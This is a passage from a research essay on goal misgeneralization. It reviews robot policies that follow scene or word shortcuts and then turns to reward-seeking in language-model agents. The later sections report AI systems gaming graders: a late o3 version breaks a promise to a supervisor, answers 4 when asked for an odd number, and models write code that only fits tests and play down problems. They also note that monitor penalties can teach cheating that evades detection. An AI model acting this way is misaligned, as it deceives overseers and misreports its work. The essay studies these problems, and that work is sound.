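| Goal | 10.0 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Average | 69.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 71.4 |
| Average with instructions | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

The Goal row matches the 1/k ceiling for ten tasks in one scene. In the other three suites, a policy can complete nearly all tasks without an instruction.

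As with SIMA, training a model without instructions shows only how much it can infer about the task from the scene. Withholding the instruction from a model trained with instructions measures how much that model depends on them, setting aside any confusion that the missing input causes.

The last column shows that the scene alone is enough for about 71% success. OpenVLA-OFT gets almost all of that without its instruction, so it behaves much like a policy that never had one. π0 gets only 18.5% without its instruction. It could have learned to rely on the scene, but it seems to have relied on the words instead, which identified the task just as well. Low uncertainty about the task therefore doesn't necessarily make a model ignore language.

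Lian and colleagues ran the same comparison on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks. Their model succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them. With 50 trials per task, a gap that small could be due to chance.

They also trained on two large collections of real recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The model's error in predicting actions was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they take as a sign that even varied real data contain visual shortcuts. But in a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the same kind of model with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. So the model that received instructions can't have relied entirely on those shortcuts.

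### Changing the instruction

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that creates a conflict between the instruction and the scene, which removing the instruction doesn't do. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that the robot could do there. In some tasks, the new target is an object that was only part of the background during fine-tuning. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it completed the task paired with that scene in training.

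| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the request | Completed the scene's training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These are mostly competent failures. π0.5 completed the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one.

To test whether the robots did the old task because they couldn't do the new one, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene in one suite and repeated the same requests. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Some of the gain may be luck, because the gripper had fewer wrong objects to grab. Even so, π0.5 could evidently do many of the tasks it had failed, which is the condition Shah and colleagues set for calling a failure goal misgeneralization.

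OpenVLA-OFT is harder to classify. Its success rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so it may also have lacked the ability to do most of these tasks.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two other tasks. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and most demonstrations used the middle one. The robot touched the left cup in only 20% of the trials that asked for it, and the right cup in only 30%.

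A few more demonstrations of the rarer tasks helped a lot. Across four such tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one each, and 22 of 40 with two each. With two each, the common task still made up 20 of the scene's 24 demonstrations (83%), about the same imbalance as in a blue-carpet room where 80 of 100 requests are for the sphere. The extra demonstrations also taught the robot how to perform the rarer tasks, so the gain isn't all due to better use of the instruction.

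### When the camera selects the task

Xing and colleagues showed that a robot can choose its task based on the camera angle, which a designer is less likely to think of checking than an object on the table.

They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of real demonstrations. One showed the robot handling one object, filmed from the left, and the other showed it handling a second object, filmed from the right. Then they tested each instruction with the camera from the other set. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

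| Fine-tuning data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each with its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The second row is the most interesting result here for the case that goal diversity works. Adding the third object left the first two tied to their cameras. If it made up a third of the data, the camera still carried 0.67 bits of information about the request, and a policy could have kept using the camera for the first two objects while reading the instruction for the third. Instead, the robot stopped using the camera as a cue altogether. It seems to have learned from one object that the camera doesn't matter and applied this to the others, so not every correlation had to be broken separately. The experiment was small,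 with ten trials per condition, and it would be good to repeat it with hundreds of objects, only a few of them like the third.

Xing and colleagues could vary the data more finely in simulation. They pooled two sets of LIBERO demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, and again tested the exchanged pairings. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening each range or bringing the two ranges closer together reduced this reliance. The policies stopped relying on the camera angle before they learned to do the task properly, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero.

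More object positions and instructions in each set also helped the two models that received language, but not a third policy that received only images. Xing and colleagues suggest that without language, this policy couldn't identify which image features mattered.

They also edited existing recordings by cutting objects out of the images and pasting them into scenes from the other set. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, where the editing was cruder.

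### Moving the object

The experiments so far test whether the instruction or the surroundings control the robot. A robot controlled by the instruction may still not be looking for the named object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models by recording where the gripper first closed.

In the first test, the requested object and another object swapped places while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper where the requested object had been in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

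This result has two possible explanations. The robot might be using a scene shortcut, doing what it always did in this scene, or an instruction shortcut, going to where the soup used to be whenever it is given the words "alphabet soup". Both shortcuts lead to the same spot. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues kept a scene as it was in training but asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training task. The hand could then go to the place it always went in that scene, to the requested object's old position, or to where the object actually was.

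| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Where the named object stood in its own training | The named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers are episodes, out of 100 in each of the first two rows and 200 in each of the others. The first three models used the scene shortcut, and the three π models used the instruction shortcut. The hand went to the requested object in two of the 1,000 episodes.

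For the π models, the instruction is decisive in the first two senses. Changing it changes where the hand goes, and in most cases it overrides the scene's usual task. But the robot doesn't act on the instruction's meaning. An experimenter who only swapped instructions, leaving every object in its usual place, would have concluded that the models understood the instructions.

The result also suggests a different reading of some of the LIBERO-CF figures. LIBERO's Object suite puts the objects its tasks request in only two places. If someone asks for the butter in the soup's scene, the soup may be standing where the butter stood in training. A robot that goes there touches the soup, and LIBERO-CF counts this as doing the scene's usual task, even though the robot went there because of the word "butter". This could be why π0 did the usual task in 45.0% of LIBERO-CF's Object episodes but, without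 an instruction, in only 26.8% of the original Object episodes.

*APT* (2026) offers an argument for why some models rely on the scene rather than the words. If the scene almost determines the instruction, a policy that ignores language has nearly the same training error as one that uses it. Ignoring language is also simpler, so training tends towards it, at least if the part of the network that produces movements starts from random weights. The π models started LIBERO fine-tuning with that part already trained on other robot data, which may be why they didn't learn to ignore language. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that networks of different designs can differ in how readily they take visual shortcuts, even after training on the same data. A designer therefore can't predict from the data alone which shortcut a model will take.

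Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the instruction shortcut with a different method. They altered LIBERO's instructions and scenes in 381 ways and labelled what π0.5 did. In 52% of cases it repeated the original task, and in another 15% it performed some other task from its training. It followed the altered request, or nearly did, in 27%, and showed no recognizable aim in only 4%.

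The robot still adjusted its movements to what it saw. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by 10 centimetres, the hand followed it. In nine tests they swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the hand adjusted to the shift but went for the wrong object, the one now near the named object's old place. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 reached every target they had moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30, and 24% of those moved further. It seems that the instruction fixes the destination and vision then corrects the last part of the movement. A test that moved objects only slightly would therefore miss the shortcut.

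The retrieved behaviour can be as simple as moving in one direction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a coffee-making task that recombines colours and positions. It describes a policy in which the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes did reach the moved object, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why only sometimes. Networks of this kind break their input into small units called tokens, such as words and patches of an image, and use further tokens to work out the movement. Through a process called attention, each token can take in information from others. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attended to that object in the image after it had moved. In π0.5, this was 6.4 times the average for the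 image. In the four other models they measured this way, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times. π0.5 could apparently still find the object by its name, and yet its hand usually went to the old place.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements in two ways:

1. The image tokens read the instruction, and the movement tokens then read the image. This route can connect a name to wherever the object is now.
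2. The movement tokens read the instruction directly, without going through the image.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by preventing one group of tokens from attending to another. Their count for this test was stricter and excluded reaches for objects that happened to be at another task's training location. The intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes by this count.

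| Condition | Reached the moved object | Went to its training place |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 | 119 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 |

The route through the image guides the hand to the moved object, while the direct route pulls it back to the object's old position. The robot also completed the whole task in 81 episodes with the direct route blocked, compared with 15 otherwise. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern.

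In a further test, the image tokens received a request for the orange juice, while the movement tokens received a request for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the hand went to where the second object had been during training. It never went there when the movement tokens received the original request or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct route from the instruction to the movement tokens carries a remembered place.

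None of this is visible in the original scenes. There, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, because the object was in its usual place and both routes led to it. Nothing in training would have weakened one route in favour of the other. The lamp that was always on is the same kind of case, except that here the network has been examined and both policies were found inside it.

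π0 is different. With either route blocked, it still never reached the moved object by the strict count in the main test. From the outside it fails in much the same way as π0.5, but its image route doesn't single out the named object, so there is nothing for the direct route to override. Blocking attention is also a crude intervention, and even in π0.5 it left the hand missing the object in most episodes.

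### Sixteen goals in one scene

LIBERO mostly pairs each scene with one task, so it doesn't show much about what happens when designers vary the goals within a scene. *RoboFollow* varies them, with 75 training tasks that share six starting scenes, four of which serve 16 tasks each. Knowing the scene leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 in LIBERO. RoboFollow separately scores whether the robot went for the right target and whether it carried out the movement.

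By the removal test, training on varied goals made the instruction decisive. A fine-tuned π0.5 completed 79.6% to 100% of tasks across the four groups of scenes with its instruction, and 0% to 9.4% without it.

The next two tests went less well. These are the percentages for choosing the right target or action:

| Test | π0.5, spatial relations | π0, spatial relations | π0.5, object properties | π0, object properties |
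|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Same instructions, objects exchanged | 45.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Same layout, familiar words in new combinations | 58.0 | 4.1 | 32.4 | 36.3 |

In training, each object stayed in its usual place, so a policy that linked phrases to places could score nearly 100%. Swapping the objects showed that π0 relied on this link completely in the spatial tasks and that π0.5 relied on it partly. This supports the view that goal diversity removes some correlations and shifts the policy's reliance to others. Sixteen goals per scene broke the link between the scene and the task, but the link between the words and the place remained because nothing in training contradicted it. This second link is also harder to notice, because the robot now responds to every change of instruction.

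### What other training data can do

More of the same data barely helps. When *RoboFollow* doubled the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50, π0.5's score on new word combinations rose from 33.5% to 37.8%, but its score in ordinary scenes rose by about as much. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score with exchanged objects from 72.8% to 79.0%, while the score on new combinations stayed at about 32%. When Chen and colleagues varied the share of LIBERO's original demonstrations from a quarter to all of them, success with exchanged positions or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success in ordinary scenes.

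Training on data in which the same instruction requires different movements helped. Chen and colleagues made such data by mirroring LIBERO scenes and their recorded movements from left to right, then keeping the attempts that succeeded. Training on each original together with its mirrored counterpart raised π0.5's average success with exchanged positions from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, they compared two sets of 400 demonstrations, and success at positions the robot hadn't trained on rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

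In their first attempt, they mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back, and success in the ordinary scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Variation helps only if the agent can see it, and from the camera's position the mirrored scenes looked much like the originals, so the robot had to learn two different movements for nearly the same picture.

Lian and colleagues changed the training method instead. Their method, LangForce, rewards the network when its planned action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. It raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the simulator that looked different from the training data. With real blocks of an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the standard model. But in *RoboFollow*'s object-property tasks, a model trained with LangForce chose correctly only 6.3% of the time after the objects were exchanged.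 An action can make the instruction easy to guess and still be wrong. For example, a robot that always reaches left for "purple sphere" will do so even when the sphere is on the right.

### Correcting a trained policy

Fang and colleagues adapted the classifier-free guidance that DeepMind used for SIMA to exaggerate the difference that the instruction makes to the predicted movement. On LIBERO-CF, this raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. The rate reached 46.3% when a separate model, trained only on images, predicted the movement without an instruction. With that model, completed requests rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and completions of the scene's usual task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%.

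That helps against the scene shortcut, but the same method can make the instruction shortcut worse, because it amplifies whatever effect the words have. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0.5 after moving the alphabet soup, the robot reached the soup in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 without it. Most of the time it closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. In *RoboFollow*, guidance lowered π0.5's score even in the training scenes, from 93.6% to 55.9% at the weaker of two settings. This is probably because, with 16 possible tasks, the movement predicted without an instruction is a guess, and subtracting it adds noise.

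Zhang and colleagues' alternative treats the two routes separately. At each step in generating a movement, it measures what each route contributes, amplifies the contribution of the route through the image and subtracts that of the direct route:

ṽ = v + 5v_image − v_direct.

Here v is the network's usual prediction. When objects in the Object suite were swapped, the method raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the named object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks dropped only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Some of the test episodes had also been used to choose the weights, but the gain was about as large on the others, from 18.2% to 42.5%. The method required no retraining, so the robot must already have had the skill to complete many of the tasks it was failing.

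The correction depends on what information the network has retained. It raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but didn't increase reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw attention to the right object. The method produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes when applied to π0.

### Does broader training avoid this?

Almost all of these results come from models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, often with each object in nearly the same place every time. They show that such data can lead a broadly trained model to take shortcuts, but not that a model trained on thousands of tasks in hundreds of rooms would take the same ones. *RoboFollow* limits its conclusions to its fine-tuning set-up.

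Narrow fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 lacked the link between an object's name and its position in the image even before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, although the general image-and-text model it was built from had that link. π0.5 kept the link through its own broad robot training. Broad training can therefore either preserve this ability or remove it.

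Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment without any narrow fine-tuning. The dataset pools more than a million robot recordings from sources that share hardly any tasks. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another laboratory's part of the data.

Physical Intelligence's own tests are more encouraging. For *π0.5* (2025), the company trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, then asked each to put particular items into a drawer or a sink. Versions trained on more locations picked the requested item more often, including when it came from a category they hadn't trained on. This experiment varied locations rather than goals. But a new home also puts familiar objects in new places, where a shortcut that ignores the instruction fails, so it makes sense that instruction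 following improved along with general competence.

A year later, *π0.7* (2026) reported a test much like the blue-carpet room. The company set up scenes in which the robot had always done the same thing in the training data, and asked for something else. π0.7 could do what was asked in the tasks tested, and it followed instructions in new environments significantly better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. Its training combined more diverse data with more detailed prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to a larger number of goals alone. The result is good evidence that the instruction can override the scene in a broadly trained robot. It doesn't show whether the robot looks for the named object or goes to where such objects usually are. Swapping two objects on the table, with no fine-tuning beforehand, would be an easy way to test this.

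## Language-model agents: following the request or seeking the reward

The robots in these tests learned by copying demonstrations. Language-model agents, which write code, operate software and look things up for a user, get much of their training from scores instead. Their goal input is the user's request, such as "fix this bug". Like SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, they have the advantage of starting from a model that understands most requests before anyone trains it to act on them.

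Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning in many environments. An environment consists of a task, the files and tools for doing it, and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. For a coding task, the grader might run tests on the agent's code. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments at about a million and reports that reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than the original training on text. For example, Reflection AI trained its model Beam on text with 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for another four weeks. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which would be about 100 per environment if they were spread evenly over a million environments.

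### What stays the same in every environment

Requests, files and tools differ from one environment to the next, but in nearly all of them something grades the result. An agent that can guess what its grader checks can earn more reward almost anywhere, whereas knowing about the lamp that was always on in training earned an agent nothing. AdA observed its reward as it acted, but a language model usually has to predict it. Bronson Schoen, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that there isn't always a single grader, but that enough environments contain a literal one for models to reason about it and search for it.

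*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles for points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

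The second example shows why more varied training may not help. In CoinRun, designers could correct the habit of running to the end of the level by moving the coin, because the reward moved with it. They can't separate the reward from the grade in this way, because the reward always follows the grade. As in XLand, seeking reward scores the same as following the request when the request and the grade agree, and higher when they differ. Following the request scores higher only when the reward-seeking agent misjudges its grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the training distribution, the standard remedy for a proxy, may fail here.

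### How a habit spreads during training

A stronger claim is that variety promotes reward-seeking, rather than merely failing to remove it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research reports that experiments across several training pipelines support the framework.

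An earlier toy model by Meinke, one of the framework's authors, shows how such an effect can arise. In *Physics of RL*, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't:

1. In a given environment, a share p of attempts includes this reasoning. Those attempts earn s on average and the others earn l, so the average reward is ps + (1 − p)l.
2. Training moves p in whichever direction raises the average reward. The log-odds of p change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l).
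3. Both skills, s and l, improve with practice, in proportion to how many attempts use them. Both can eventually reach the same maximum.
4. Some of each improvement carries over to other environments.

At first p rises slowly, because p(1 − p) is 250 times smaller when one attempt in 1,000 includes the reasoning than when half of them do. Meanwhile the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, and once l catches up with s, the pressure on p disappears. Each additional environment gives p another push, so above some number of environments, which the essay calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking takes over before l catches up. This number is higher when the reasoning is rarer at the start. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity showed the same pattern.

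The toy model adds environments without taking training away from the existing ones, so it doesn't quite address fixed compute. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation that makes this case easier to work out. When a model trains on many prompts, the probability π_i of its giving response i to one of them changes by

Δπ_i = η π_i f_i + noise,

where η is the learning rate. The term f_i adds up how much better than average related responses scored on every prompt in training, weighted by how far an update on one prompt carries over to another. Since the change is proportional to π_i, the log-odds between two responses shift by about η(f_i − f_j) with each update.

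### A trick, a habit and a fixed budget

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 updates, divided evenly among N environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and each update there adds 0.05 to the trick's score. Working out what the grader checks earns less reward but works in every environment, so an update in any of them adds 0.01 to that habit's score in all of them. A strategy that scores 1 point higher than its rival is about 2.7 times as common. The trick starts at 0 and the habit at −5, so the habit is about 150 times rarer at the start.

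| Environments | Updates in each | Final score of each trick | Final score of the habit | More common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | Trick |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 5 | Trick, by about 150 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 5 | Habit, by about 12 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Habit, by about 90 to 1 |

The habit gains 10 points in every row, while the budget is divided among the tricks. If the habit started at −8, it would need 25 environments to match the tricks instead of 10. The example keeps each strategy's gain per update constant, but in real training the gains shrink as a strategy approaches the maximum score.

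But following the request also works in every environment. One commenter on *Physics of RL* made a similar point about arithmetic, which carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Suppose following the request starts at 0 and also gains 0.01 per update in every environment. It then finishes at 10 in every row of the table, 5 points ahead of the grader habit, whether there is one environment or a hundred. Training in varied environments therefore prevents the local tricks from winning, but doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them.

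Flawed graders could determine the outcome. If reward-seeking gains 0.012 per update because some graders reward the wrong thing, its deficit falls from 5 to 3 after 1,000 updates and disappears after 2,500. Such flaws are common enough to matter. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write code that only fits the test cases, train on test data and play down problems. Even an accurate grader can favour reward-seeking if the request leaves out something the grader checks. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

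The outcome also depends on how strong each strategy is before reinforcement learning begins. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the model's initial state influences which patterns come to dominate. Following the request therefore has a head start in a language model that already tends to do so, but not in an agent trained from random weights.

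Two other objections to the toy model lead to opposite conclusions about how likely reward-seeking is. The model treats reward-seeking and ordinary skill as separate, but an agent that knows exactly what a grader rewards still has to write the code. One reader argued that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in this way, it isn't worth learning. The same reader pointed out that one skill that works everywhere may be easier to learn than thousands of local ones, which would make reward-seeking more likely.

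### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Measuring reward-seeking requires a conflict between the request and the reward. A shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a user asking a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. Data beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

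Højmark and colleagues picked such examples by hand, and a model can also recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers therefore taught models what graders want through further training instead of through the prompt. They used imitation news articles, academic papers and textbooks that presented the claim about what graders want as true.

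They trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

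where rate₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions and rate₂ how often the second did. If both copies always follow the grader, the gap is 100 percentage points, and if both always follow the user, it is −100. Documents that merely bring comprehensions to mind would raise both rates and leave the gap at zero.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

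### Early and late versions of o3

The main experiment used versions of o3 saved at several stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which trained for capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, later versions tended to follow the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

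Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
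| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar contrast between early and late versions.

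These effects are large, but they only partly show whether the reward overrides the request. A list comprehension and a for-loop can both do what a user asked, so the request leaves the choice of coding style open, as with the useless key in the grid. In the promise test, breaking the promise also completed the assigned task. The odd-number example is a direct conflict, but it comes from a single transcript. Some broader evidence comes from evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, in which two versions of o3 acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

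The experiment also can't show that variety caused the trend, because later versions had more training of every kind and nobody trained a second o3 on fewer environments with the same compute. The trend could also have come from more practice at a constant level of variety, as in the example where a flawed grader closes the gap after 2,500 updates, or from growing awareness of how training works. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this more directly by taking a language model that sometimes reasons about reward, training copies of it on different numbers of environments, and measuring how common the reasoning has to be at the start before it takes over.

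The documents used in this measurement could themselves change the model's behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that training on documents that only discuss reward hacking can make a model do more or less of it. Comparing two copies cancels out effects that both sets of documents share, but a later version of o3 might still absorb claims about graders more readily because it has had more experience with graders.

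The gap also doesn't show why a model favors the grader. It could value high scores for their own sake or want them as a way to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists further possibilities, such as caring about the return on a single action rather than the reward for a whole episode. Some readers of o3's reasoning thought it simply wanted reward in the current episode. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied that reasoning replied that "we can't tell what it is".

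The trend also didn't appear when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks isn't enough on its own to make a model seek reward.

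### Evidence that following requests generalizes

Older evidence suggests that training on many kinds of request helps a model follow new ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions, and held out whole types of task. The model did better on the held-out types when it was trained on more types of task. But the training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

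Better scores didn't prove that such models used the meaning of their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that models often learned a task just as quickly when its instructions were irrelevant or misleading. The examples alone were enough to reveal the task, much as a LIBERO scene alone is enough to reveal a robot's task. Current models follow unusual requests far more reliably than those did.

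More recently, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the areas covered in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. So reinforcement learning on varied tasks can make good behaviour generalise as well as bad. But a reward-seeker that recognised these benchmarks as graded tests might also score well on them, so measuring the models' grader gap before and after this training would make the result more convincing.

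Developers can also try to ensure that the grade always matches the request. XLand does this by computing the reward directly from the goal formula. In the example with the fixed budget, a grade that always matches the request removes the extra 0.002 per update, and following the request keeps its lead of 5 points. This protects a model that starts out following requests, but it wouldn't correct one that had already begun to seek reward, since both strategies would earn the same. Most requests are also harder to turn into a formula than "hold the purple sphere".

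When a grader can't be exact, developers can add a monitor that detects cheating and lowers the score. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that such penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of parameters to the model and confines whatever the model learns from detected cheating to those parameters. The developer deletes them after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.
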